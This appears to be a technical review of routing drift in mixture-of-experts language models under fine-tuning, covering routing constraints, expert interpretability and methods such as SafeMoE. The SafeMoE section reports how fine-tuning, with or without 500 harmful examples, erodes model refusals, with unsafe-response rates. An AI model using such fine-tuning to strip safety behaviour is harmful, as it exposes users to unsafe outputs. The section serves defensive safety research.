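Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and has averages of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The biases are 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. A token with logits of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5 would normally use experts 2 and 3. With β = 1, adding the biases changes its logits to 1.59, 1.50, 1.30 and −0.29, so it uses experts 1 and 2. The router can still send the token to expert 3 by learning a higher logit for that expert.

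Lee and colleagues trained Moonlight on 20,000 mathematics examples or 20,000 coding examples. They switched the bias off for testing, so the scores reflect the trained router alone.

| Training method | Mathematics training: mathematics tests | Mathematics training: other tests | Coding training: coding tests | Coding training: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 29.4% | 15.7% | 28.3% | 35.8% |
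| Load-balancing loss | 31.9% | 15.0% | 30.7% | 35.6% |
| Router Prior Bias | 45.8% | 19.5% | 41.4% | 38.7% |

The other three methods did about as well. The four methods averaged 27.2 to 28.3% across all nine benchmarks after mathematics training, compared with 20.3% with no limit. These scores are low, so answer formatting may explain some of the differences, as it probably did for the MMLU results described earlier.

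Router Prior Bias also beat the load-balancing loss on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, but Lee and colleagues report that its advantage over fine-tuning with no limit on routing changes varies between models. The case against a load-balancing loss is therefore stronger than the case for keeping the router near its base version.

The gains also don't seem to require preserving the exact experts. The bias still worked about as well when the researchers shuffled the target averages among experts that often work together.

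They conclude that routing should be constrained softly, because a strict version of their method did much worse. That version sent every token in a question through the same few experts, those with the highest averages for that question, and did the same for each answer. The drop could come from losing token-by-token routing during training or from switching back to normal routing for testing. The result doesn't show what would happen if each token kept its own base-model route. The main comparison also lacks a plain frozen router, the most natural strict alternative.

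*ReMoE* retrains only the routers so that neighbouring tokens reuse experts, which helps devices that can't keep every expert in fast memory. A KL penalty keeps each new router close to a frozen copy of the old one, which is meant to preserve what the routers learned in pretraining while allowing the intended change.

### Keeping harmful requests on their usual routes

A limit on routing changes can also apply only to the inputs where a change would do the most harm. Earlier studies found that a safety-trained model's refusals depend heavily on a small number of experts. Kim and colleagues therefore asked whether fine-tuning changes how a model routes harmful requests, and developed *SafeMoE* (ICLR 2026), a penalty to prevent such changes.

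As described earlier, they measured drift as the KL divergence at the last token of each harmful request. They tracked it in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite during two kinds of fine-tuning. One used 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a set of harmless general instructions. The other mixed 5,000 dialogue summaries with 500 harmful examples. They used a separate safety classifier to measure the share of each model's responses to harmful requests that were unsafe.

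Drift and unsafe responses both increased during training and were strongly correlated in all three models. Both increased more when the data included harmful examples, but the harmless data also made the models noticeably less safe.

To apply the penalty, Kim and colleagues first record the starting model's router logits for 100 harmful requests. Once per epoch, they interrupt ordinary fine-tuning and train the model to reduce

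penalty = average over requests and layers of KL(softmax(z/τ) ‖ softmax(z′/τ))

*z* and *z′* are the starting and current logits at the request's last token. A temperature τ below 1 focuses the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the top expert's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. The researchers chose the lowest τ that reduced accuracy on the new task by at most 1%.

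This adds little training. If the harmful requests come in batches of 32, like the other data, the penalty accounts for about a dozen updates in a run of more than 500. It slowed OLMoE's training by only 2%.

In the main tests, the models trained on data for summarizing dialogues or writing SQL database queries, with the 500 harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses. For comparison, it includes SafeInstr, an existing defence that adds safe examples to the training data.

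| Model | Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| OLMoE | SQL | 0 | 64 | 41 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SQL | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SQL | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 |

SafeMoE's task scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The method also worked on five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, that were fine-tuned only on harmful examples. These models gave unsafe responses 67 to 84% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2 to 8% with SafeMoE.

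### Does steadier routing prevent the harm?

The correlation between drift and harm is weak evidence that one causes the other. It comes from checkpoints along the same training runs, and almost anything that changes steadily during fine-tuning would correlate with rising harm.

The experiments also don't separate routing from the rest of the network. In the main tests, Kim and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the attention weights, leaving the routers and experts unchanged. All the measured drift therefore came from changed hidden states (the W Δh term in the earlier equation), and the penalty could reduce drift only by changing those states.

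Those hidden states also feed the experts and all the later layers. Bringing them closer to their original values could restore refusals even if the choice of experts didn't matter.

SafeMoE's penalty also gives the model extra training on harmful requests, which might help regardless of routing. The comparison with SafeInstr suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. SafeInstr slowed training about as much as SafeMoE did and taught the model safe responses directly, while SafeMoE's penalty never trains the model on a refusal. Yet the model gave far more unsafe responses with SafeInstr. SafeMoE's penalty also acts on every layer and in separate steps, however, so the two methods differ in more than whether they target routing.

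The researchers also fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights, and SafeMoE reduced unsafe responses from 58% to 2%. They argue that this confirms the central role of routing, since the model stayed safe even though the experts could change freely. But the penalty could now change every weight too, so the result has the same ambiguity.

SafeMoE's penalty also pushed routing probabilities above their starting levels for the experts that had ranked highest on harmful requests. Kim and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Qwen1.5-MoE became slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning. They treat these experts as safety-critical, but a high rank alone doesn't show that refusals depend on them.

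Researchers could use a forced-routing test, like those described earlier, to check whether rerouting causes the loss of refusals. They would take a model made unsafe by ordinary fine-tuning, make it follow the starting model's routes on harmful requests, and see whether it refused again. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* ran a similar test on prompt tuning and found that most of the rerouting was a by-product, so rerouting may not be the cause here.

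Another option is to replace the penalty with one that restores only the part of the hidden state that does not affect routing. If this protected the model equally well, the protection would not require steadier routing.

The method is useful to developers whichever explanation is right. Drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers, and penalizing only the upper half of the layers worked about as well as penalizing all of them. The tests measured task accuracy and general knowledge, but not whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

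### Steady router scores with different experts

ExpertCondenser, a fine-tuning method from He and colleagues, seems at first to hold routing in place too. It changed the router's probabilities less, and the layers' outputs more, than either ordinary fine-tuning or DenseMixer, which runs every expert during training. They conclude that their method changes what the experts compute while preserving the base model's routing.

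However, the method itself changes which experts are used. It drops the load-balancing loss and trains the selection biases described earlier. During training, the biases fall for experts that are less useful for the task. Two "condenser" experts in each layer also run for every token. Unlike with ordinary shared experts, the router still gives them a weight for each token.

Because they process every token, the condenser experts get a steadier training signal than ordinary experts.

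The number of experts per token stays the same, so the condenser experts displace others. A token that used neither condenser expert in the base model can keep at most four of its six experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and at most two of its four in Qwen1.5-MoE. The biases also change which other experts are selected. He and colleagues report that the biases produce a substantially different ranking of experts, particularly in later layers.

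Router KL doesn't measure either effect, so ExpertCondenser keeps the router's scores close to the base model's while probably changing many routes. The number of changed routes depends on how often tokens already used the condenser experts. The paper is inconsistent about this, describing these experts as consistently active in one place and attributing their benefit to earlier underuse in another.

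The method does improve accuracy. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of model and training data, by 1.6 to 7.8 points, and beat DenseMixer by 1.0 to 3.3 points. The ablations show where the improvement comes from. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests after training on about 7,000 problems:

| Version | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with load-balancing loss | 65.3 | 56.4 |
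| Without the loss | 70.4 | 59.0 |
| Without the loss, with biases | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Without the loss, with biases and condenser experts | 73.1 | 63.4 |
| With the loss and condenser experts | 71.0 | 60.9 |

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dropping the load-balancing loss produced most of the improvement and was enough to match DenseMixer's score of 70.4. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the condenser experts helped most. The biases added less than a point in either model.

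The choice of which experts became condensers made little difference. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five ways of choosing them, including at random, gave averages between 72.4 and 73.1. The range was wider on Qwen1.5-MoE, from 61.8 to 63.4, but even the worst choice scored higher than having no condenser experts.

He and colleagues also tested whether the router's weights on the condenser experts matter. Replacing these weights with a fixed weight of 1 lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's average from 63.4 to 59.3, so they conclude that the weights need to vary by token. But the router's weights come from a softmax over 60 experts and are usually far below 1, so the fixed weight also made the condenser experts' contributions much larger. A fixed weight equal to the router's average would be a fairer comparison.

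Changing the biases too quickly did serious damage, although slow changes did little harm. Qwen1.5-MoE's average score stayed near 59 with step sizes up to 0.001, then fell to 45.4 at 0.003 and 17.0 at 0.01. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was more sensitive, dropping from 71.2 at 0.0001 to 60.3 at 0.001. These runs had no condenser experts, and the biases affect only which experts the model selects, so forcing that selection to change too fast can ruin fine-tuning.

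Large changes in router scores don't necessarily hurt learning. DenseMixer beat ordinary fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve comparisons, even though both methods changed the router's probabilities substantially.

Router KL also predicted forgetting poorly. When He and colleagues trained OLMoE on common-sense questions, its average mathematics score fell to 11.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, 11.9 with ExpertCondenser and 6.4 with DenseMixer. ExpertCondenser kept router scores the steadiest, but its mathematics score was only 0.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. Ordinary fine-tuning and DenseMixer both changed the router a lot, yet their mathematics scores differed by 4.9 points.

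He et al. also trained Qwen1.5-MoE on general instructions and again measured its mathematics scores. The model averaged 33.1 with ExpertCondenser and 31.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. They link this difference to steadier routing, but ExpertCondenser did better on only four of the seven tests.

### Moving routes on purpose

Deng and colleagues take the opposite approach with RA-MoE, which trains a model to route other languages more like English. They noticed that languages whose middle-layer routing differed more from English also tended to have larger performance gaps. The method has three stages:

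1. The model answers the same questions in English and in the target language. The researchers mark the questions that it gets right only in English.
2. In the middle layers, they find up to eight "task experts" per layer. These are the experts whose average router probability is most above its level on general English text when the model solves the task correctly in English.
3. They fine-tune on the target language with an added penalty. On the marked questions, it pushes the router probabilities of the task experts towards those recorded for English.

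The penalty is a KL divergence that treats all the other experts as a single group. It has two parts:

KL = KL(total shares) + m × KL(division among task experts)

Here *m* is the total probability that the task experts receive in English. The first part compares this total between the two languages, and the second compares how it is divided among the experts. Suppose two task experts receive 0.3 and 0.1 in English, but 0.1 each in Bengali. The first part is 0.105 and the second is 0.052, for a penalty of 0.157. Most of the penalty arises because the task experts receive half as much total probability in Bengali.

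Across three models, three tasks and six languages, RA-MoE beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 combinations and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. It also brought the target languages' routing closer to English routing, while ordinary fine-tuning did so only slightly.

The gain depended on where the penalty applied. These are Qwen1.5-MoE's scores on school mathematics problems:

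| Version | Bengali | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.5 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
| Penalty in all layers | 30.2 | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on all training questions | 31.4 | 50.2 | 59.3 |
| Penalty on all experts separately | 31.5 | 50.5 | 59.4 |
| Full RA-MoE | 32.9 | 52.0 | 61.3 |

Aligning the early and late layers as well removed most of the benefit. Routing in those layers differs more between languages, perhaps because the model has to read and write different words. Making it match English could therefore interfere with useful processing. A penalty that was too strong also interfered with ordinary learning.

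Aligning routing with a language other than English can also help. When Deng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite on Japanese, aligning its routing with Chinese raised the score by 1.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and aligning it with Spanish raised the score by 1.2, compared with 3.1 for English. The model was best at the task in English, so the benefit may depend on how well it performs in the language whose routing it copies.

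These results are ambiguous in the same way as SafeMoE's. RA-MoE freezes the routers and trains small matrices added to the experts, so the penalty changes routing by changing what experts in lower layers add to the hidden state. This may make the target language's hidden states more like the English ones, which could improve the answers even without the changed routes.

Another comparison suggests that changing routes without training the model achieves little. An existing method that does this, by steering tokens towards experts used for English, raised average scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. It may have picked less useful routes than RA-MoE, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger effect from routing.

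### Which routes are worth holding?

SafeMoE and RA-MoE both train router probabilities towards previously recorded routing. SafeMoE uses the starting model's routing for the same request, because that model already refuses it. RA-MoE uses the routing for an English translation, because the starting model gets the question wrong in the target language. Whether to preserve or change a route should therefore depend on how well the model already handles that input.

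A narrow limit is also less likely to block learning. SafeMoE constrains only the last token of harmful requests, so text from the new task can still change routes. This may explain why its task scores barely changed. A limit on every token would also restrict the new task, which could hinder learning that depends on the router. For example, a strict limit would have prevented most of the gain from router-only training in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*.

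It isn't clear how often this happens. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics and coding experiments on Moonlight, soft routing limits applied to all the training text were associated with better learning. Some tasks may need only small routing changes, or a model may compensate for restricted routing by changing its experts. The strict version of Router Prior Bias can't settle the question, because it removed token-by-token routing altogether.

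### Adding experts for new material

Another way to protect existing routes is to put new learning in new experts. *LEGO*, presented at ICML 2026, adds experts for a new domain and trains the router to send that domain's tokens to them. It also keeps the existing experts' weights close to their values in the previous checkpoint. The paper reports a consistently better balance between learning new material and keeping old abilities.

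Keeping the old experts' weights steady doesn't guarantee that tokens keep their old routes, because new experts can receive higher logits than the old ones. The toy layer described at the start gave its four experts logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.5, and selected the first two. If a fifth expert receives a logit of 1.6, it replaces expert 2 even though no existing weight has changed.

In models that apply the softmax before selecting experts, a new expert can lower the weights of the selected experts even when the router doesn't select it. For example, adding a fifth expert with a logit of 1.0 would lower the weights of experts 1 and 2 from 0.46 and 0.28 to 0.39 and 0.24. Training the router to favour new experts only on new material should reduce both problems, but old text that resembles the new domain could still be routed to different experts.

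Studies outside text-only models have found the same difficulty. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) examines models that learn new categories over time and identifies adding experts as a cause of routing drift. Its method preserves the routing for old categories while the model learns new ones. *On Token’s Dilemma* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that process images and text still forget when developers add new experts and freeze the old ones.

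A model can avoid forgetting, however, even when its router changes. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes BAR, a method that trains experts for different domains separately and then combines them in one model. Replacing the model's coding expert with a better-trained version raised coding performance by 16.5 points, and an improved mathematics expert raised mathematics performance by 13 points. In both cases, performance in other domains stayed essentially unchanged. BAR retrains the router after such an upgrade, so these stable scores don't show that tokens from the other domains kept the same routes.

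## Do interpretations of experts made on the base model still hold?

Many interpretations probably still hold after ordinary instruction tuning, but researchers have rarely checked. Rough descriptions of which tokens an expert receives are the most likely to hold. Descriptions of what the expert computes are less reliable, because tuning can change the expert even if it still receives the same tokens. Claims about what the model would lose without an expert need to be retested on the tuned model, except for a handful of unusual experts.

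### Which checkpoints the descriptions come from

Published descriptions come from both base and post-trained models, sometimes within one paper.

| Description | Model | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Family-words expert, Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE | Base |
| Written labels such as "closes LaTeX brackets", Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE | Base, judging by the name |
| Written labels from the same study | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Post-trained |
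| Paths taken by a colon, Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Post-trained, judging by the name |
| Domain-specific neurons, Zhou and colleagues | A later OLMoE release | Instruction-tuned |
| Experts with extreme outputs, Su and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mixtral | Both |

Qwen adds "Base" to the name of its pretrained release, so plain Qwen3-30B-A3B is the post-trained model, which is easy to miss. Herbst and colleagues found that their labels were more accurate for Qwen than for OLMoE and attributed this to Qwen's sparser routing, which selects 8 of 128 experts rather than 8 of 64. But the Qwen model had also been post-trained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sparser routing from that of post-training.

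### What an expert receives

An interpretation such as "this expert receives family words" can become false after fine-tuning if the router sends family words to other experts or sends more tokens of other kinds to this one. Suppose an expert processes 1,000 tokens of a text, 800 of them family words. If it keeps all 1,000 after fine-tuning but gains 1,000 tokens that aren't family words, family words fall from 80% of its input to 40%. The vocabulary specialization score for "brother" would stay at 91%, because it measures only how often "brother" is routed to this expert.

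Thérien and colleagues came closest to a proper re-test. They measured vocabulary specialization and found that it barely changed above the bottom five layers when training included some English replay. This is good evidence, but it covers one model and no post-training. For instruction tuning, the best evidence is the high correlation in expert usage between a Qwen model and its chat version, but this doesn't show whether individual tokens still go to the same experts.

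Labels based on language seem less durable. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, trained the base versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on a mix of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. They scored experts by their average router probability *a* in each language:

score = (a_Hebrew − a_English) / (a_Hebrew + a_English)

An expert counted as Hebrew-specific if its score was above 0.1, English-specific if it was below −0.1, and shared if it was in between. Crossing either threshold takes only about 22% more probability in one language than in the other.

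| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after continual pretraining | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Nemotron, after continual pretraining | 0 | 1 | 127 |

After continual pretraining, at least 33 of Nemotron's 34 language labels no longer applied, and neither did at least 31 of Qwen's 72. However, each label describes a group of unrelated experts, because the researchers averaged the scores of experts with the same number across all layers. The counts also don't show whether Qwen's 22 Hebrew-specific experts were among the original 28. The decline in language labels is plausible, since Khandelwal and colleagues also found that multilingual training spread other languages over more of OLMoE's experts.

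It is therefore reasonable to assume that a word-based description of an expert in a middle or late layer still holds after instruction tuning or continual pretraining with replay. It may not hold after fine-tuning on a single subject, which left Moonlight routing tokens to fewer than half of their original experts.

### What an expert computes

Let *E* be an expert before further training and *h* the hidden state it receives for some token, with *E′* and *h′* as the later versions. The change in the expert's output is

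E′(h′) − E(h) = [E′(h′) − E(h′)] + [E(h′) − E(h)]

The left bracket is the effect of the expert's new weights, and the right bracket is the effect of the new hidden state. Either can be large even if the token's route does not change.

In the toy layer from the start of the report, expert 1 produced (1, 0), expert 2 produced (0, 2), and the layer's output was (0.62, 0.76). Suppose fine-tuning makes expert 1 produce (0, 1) and changes nothing else. The layer's output becomes (0, 1.38). Overlap is 100% and router KL is zero, but a base-model description of what expert 1 adds to the hidden state is now wrong.

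A label such as "promotes closing brackets" can also become wrong if fine-tuning changes the matrix that projects the expert's output onto the vocabulary, or the normalization before it, because the same output can then favour different tokens.

Zhou and colleagues found that experts change internally during pretraining while their routing stays fairly stable. The same can happen during fine-tuning. When He and colleagues kept router scores close to the base model's, layer outputs still changed more than under other methods.

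Neuron rankings changed little during OLMoE's supervised fine-tuning, so most descriptions of what its experts compute probably still hold after that stage. Descriptions of Instella's experts are more doubtful. This is only an inference, because the rankings measure how much a neuron contributes but not what its contribution does.

Descriptions of an expert's outputs may also be less sensitive to rerouting than descriptions of its inputs. Herbst and colleagues measured how much the tokens each OLMoE expert promotes differ from its layer's average, and found that experts in the late layers promoted increasingly narrow sets of words. Some of these experts can process text on almost any subject and still promote the same kind of token, so they could gain or lose many inputs without making their output labels false.

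### When routes move but the computation doesn't

Training only the routers changes which tokens each expert receives, but not the function the expert computes. In the lowest mixture-of-experts layer, the input for each token is also unchanged, so an expert there produces the same output as before for any token it still receives.

The layer's output can also stay nearly the same when one expert replaces another, either because the new expert does something similar or because it has little weight. An expert with a weight of 0.03 adds little unless its output is unusually large. Forcing OLMoE to follow the altered routes of its 4-bit version, for example, had little effect on its predictions.

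*Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that learns from its own outputs under a different context. The weights are the same in both contexts, but the routes differ. The paper traces this difference from the router through the layer's output and into the hidden state. Substituting outputs from the other context showed that rerouting had a limited effect, which depended mostly on the size of the change rather than its direction. Parts of the network that process every token also limited how far the difference spread, chiefly by keeping later routes consistent. These results show that counting changed routes doesn't measure their effect, but they don't show how much routing drift from fine-tuning matters, because fine-tuning also changes the weights.

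### What the model loses without an expert

Fine-tuning can change the effect of removing an expert even if it doesn't change the expert itself. Suppose experts A and B each add 3 to the score of the correct next word, which leads the runner-up by 5. Removing A cuts the lead to 2, and the model still prefers the correct word. Now suppose fine-tuning reduces B's contribution to 0.5 and changes nothing else. Because B contributes less, the lead is only 2.5, and removing A puts the correct word 0.5 behind, so the model prefers the runner-up.

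The reverse can also happen if fine-tuning gives another expert the same ability. Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE can lose most of a token's experts in its early and middle layers with little damage, so this kind of redundancy is probably common.

Evidence from both base and post-trained models supports one causal description of experts. Su and colleagues searched for "super experts", which create the extreme values found in the hidden states of later layers. To qualify, an expert's largest output must be in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the highest. The same three experts qualified in the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B already mentioned and in two later releases, one for instructions and one for reasoning.

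These experts seem to support a basic mechanism rather than handle a particular subject. They act mainly on the first token in a text, which later tokens attend to heavily. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token's hidden state can't depend on the text that follows. This helps explain why the same experts appear in English, Chinese, mathematics and code. It also means that their stability is weak evidence of how stable ordinary experts are.

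DeepSeek-R1 has ten of these experts, and removing them lowered its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 97.6% to 4%. The researchers checked whether post-training changed which experts these were, but not whether it changed how much damage removing them does. For most other experts, nobody knows whether a removal result from a base model applies to its tuned version, so researchers should repeat the test on the tuned model.

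### How accurate the original labels were

An expert label that was wrong on the base model can't become reliable on another checkpoint. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 8 of OLMoE's 16 layers. A second model then used each label to pick out that expert's passages from a mixed set of 20. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision (the share of picked passages that were correct) and recall (the share of correct passages that were picked).

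The passages used to write the label and those used to test it came from the same pool, the 40 passages with the strongest output out of roughly 62,500. A high score therefore shows that a label fits the expert's most extreme cases, but it is little evidence that the label fits the ordinary tokens that the expert mostly processes. Fine-tuning could change how the expert handles those tokens without lowering the label's score.

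Some expert labels are wrong to begin with. One OLMoE expert was labeled "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs" because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in the examples, but it promotes verbs of all kinds after words such as "can" and "to". The label matched only a tenth of the test passages that it should have. A Qwen expert was labeled as handling philosophical and legal propositions, but it was active in explanations on any topic. If a label like these scored badly after fine-tuning, the original error might be the cause, rather than drift.

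Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict an expert's influence. They wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, such as "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should be active on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer, so any selected expert that contributes to the target word at all will rank in the top eight.

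On sentences written for other experts, the expert was absent 80% of the time. That is weak evidence on its own, because an expert chosen at random would be absent from a given token 87.5% of the time. The expert was consistently selected on the matching sentences, and this contrast is much better evidence that the labels capture something real. The tests did not remove any experts, so they support claims that an expert contributes, but not that it is necessary.

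### Whether routing follows meaning

Describing an expert in human terms assumes that the router sorts tokens in a way people can recognize. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give three reasons to doubt that it does.

One study ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 reasoning models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text and layer, the study identified the set of most frequently selected experts that together accounted for 80% of selections, then compared these sets using the Jaccard index. The overlap was about 60% both for solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models and for solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. It was much higher for two attempts at the same problem by the same reasoning model.

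The "different models" here are the ones that wrote the solutions, and each comparison counts experts within a single model. The figure should also be compared with chance. Two random lists would have an index of about 33% if each contained half of a layer's experts, and 43% if each contained 60%. The "different problems" also had a good deal in common, because every text was competition mathematics.

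The result still matters for descriptions of base models, because post-training changes a model's writing style and often leads it to produce long passages of reasoning. The model could therefore use its experts quite differently on its own responses, even if it still routed every token in a fixed text to the same experts as before.

The difference between prompts and responses mentioned earlier comes from their test of Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model. They used three pairs of prompts. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, one for the same concept in plain and mathematical language, and one for solutions in different languages. Expert usage was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. During the responses, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts didn't indicate which pairs would diverge. The test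 can't show how often this happens because it used only three pairs, which probably shared much of their wording.

In gpt-oss-20b, a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the deeper layers. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those used most on one short paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but substantially when responses were included. Someone who tested only prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts in each layer hardly mattered.

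The deeper layers may already be preparing the opening of the model's answer, which is the same for every prompt. Removing the chat template reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning stage, showed it less. If this explanation is right, post-training creates this kind of routing, and descriptions of the base model's deep-layer experts would miss it. Nobody has tested this with matched base and post-trained checkpoints.

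Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, by contrast, found evidence that meaning affects routing. They compared pairs of sentences that used a word either in the same sense or in different senses, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They also replaced a word with a close or more distant alternative, such as "splendid" or "notable" for "glorious". In all six models they tested, routes overlapped significantly more when the meaning stayed the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

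The overlap score is corrected for chance, so 0 means random agreement and 1 means identical routes. Keeping the meaning the same raised the score by at most about 0.06. For DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, that would be less than half an expert per token. The prompts asked the model to define the word, which may have made its meaning more prominent than in ordinary reading. DeepSeek-R1 is post-trained, and the prompts for the other models used a chat format, so the study doesn't show whether base models route by meaning to the same extent.

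These results are compatible because a small average difference can be statistically significant and still be of little practical use. Suppose same-meaning pairs have an average overlap 0.06 higher than different-meaning pairs, the standard deviation within each kind is 0.2, and there are 500 pairs of each kind. The difference would be nearly five times its standard error, but a randomly chosen same-meaning pair would have a higher overlap than a randomly chosen different-meaning pair only 58% of the time.

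The studies also measured different things. Olson and colleagues held the word or its context fixed, which isolates meaning, while Wang and colleagues compared whole solutions, where style, formatting and length all vary. Wang and colleagues' results are still consistent with systematic routing. They proved that similar hidden states get similar router scores, and hidden states carry some information about meaning. They also found that mathematical text and general web text differed in both hidden states and expert usage. Meaning is one of several influences on routing, so a label based only on meaning will usually be incomplete.

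Fine-tuning Moonlight on one subject replaced about three of each token's six experts. A preference for certain meanings that amounts to only half an expert could easily disappear in a change that large, or survive without being noticed. This makes it hard to know whether a label given to an expert in the base model still applies after post-training.

### Has anyone carried a label across?

No published study seems to have scored written labels of a base model's experts on the tuned version. Thérien and colleagues re-tested word assignments, Su and colleagues identified the experts with extreme outputs again, and Bar Joseph and colleagues computed new language labels without checking the old ones individually.

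*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) compares checkpoints another way, using a crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features to explain the hidden states of both a base model and its personalized version. Researchers can use this shared dictionary to check whether a feature appears in both models. This differs from scoring an existing label, but the two methods could be combined.

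OLMoE would be the easiest place to start, because it has 512 labelled experts and its developers released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. A researcher could test the existing labels on new passages in both the base and tuned models, using ordinary passages as well as those that activate each expert most strongly. With 20 passages per label, one mistake shifts accuracy by five percentage points, so small changes in a single expert would be hard to detect. An average over hundreds of experts would be much more precise.

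### A test with four combinations

A drop in a label's score wouldn't show whether the expert had changed or was receiving different tokens. A further test could distinguish these two causes, but no published study appears to have run it in full on a base model and its post-trained version.

For one layer, a researcher would run the same text through the base and tuned checkpoints and record the routes each one chooses, including the weights on the experts' outputs. They would then run the base experts and the tuned experts under both sets of routes, and check whether the description of each expert holds in each of the four combinations.

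| Base experts, base routes | Base experts, tuned routes | Tuned experts, base routes | Tuned experts, tuned routes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | The description survives on this text |
| Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails | The new routes broke it, and the expert still treats its old inputs as before |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails | The expert itself changed, which stable routing would have hidden |
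| Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Either change is enough to break it |
| Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Only the two changes together break it |
| Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Router and expert adapted to each other, so the description fits both real models but neither mixture |

With a numerical score, we can measure the effects directly. If the four scores, from left to right, were 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55, the new routes alone would lower the score by 0.05 and the new expert weights alone by 0.30. Both together would lower it by 0.35, the sum of the separate effects, so there would be no sign of an interaction.

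The main complication is that fine-tuning also changes the other layers. If the layer receives the base model's hidden states, the tuned experts get inputs they weren't trained on and may look worse than they are. Base experts face the same problem with the tuned model's hidden states. The researcher should therefore run all four combinations on both sets of hidden states, for eight runs in total. If a description holds in all four runs on base hidden states and fails in all four on tuned ones, changes in the other layers caused the failure.

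Replacing one layer at a time would also miss damage that builds up between layers, which Chu and colleagues found when they altered routes throughout their model, so the test needs a version that replaces every layer at once. One useful control is to replay each model's own routes, which should change nothing. Another is to swap in the same number of random experts. It would also be sensible to assign routes explicitly in every condition, as *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* does, even when the model would have chosen the same ones, so that overriding the router can't itself explain a difference between conditions.

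Parts of this design have precedents. Yoon and colleagues changed only the routing in a frozen model, and Xie and colleagues combined old experts with newer routers in a smaller system. The closest precedent in a large model is the DeepSeek-R1T Chimera, which Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assembly of Experts*. It combines the routed experts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with everything else from DeepSeek-V3-0324, including the routers, attention and shared experts. Without further training, the combined model reasoned about as well as R1 while using about 40% fewer tokens.

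R1's routed experts therefore still work under another model's router, and they seem to account for much of R1's reasoning ability. This counts against the audio study's suggestion that reinforcement learning mainly teaches new routes. However, V3-0324 was already a capable post-trained model, so the experts may not explain all of the Chimera's reasoning ability. Klagges and colleagues didn't test V3-0324's experts under R1's routers, and they let the routers choose freely rather than fixing the routes. The Chimera shows that experts can be moved between related models, but not that each expert keeps its old role.

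### What to re-check after each kind of training

| Training | What to re-check first |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on mixed instructions | What experts compute, then which experts the model uses in its responses |
| Fine-tuning on one subject | What every expert receives, including on text from other subjects |
| Continual pretraining | Word-based labels in the lowest layers, language labels in all layers, and what experts compute |
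| Training attention only | What experts receive, especially in the first and last layers |
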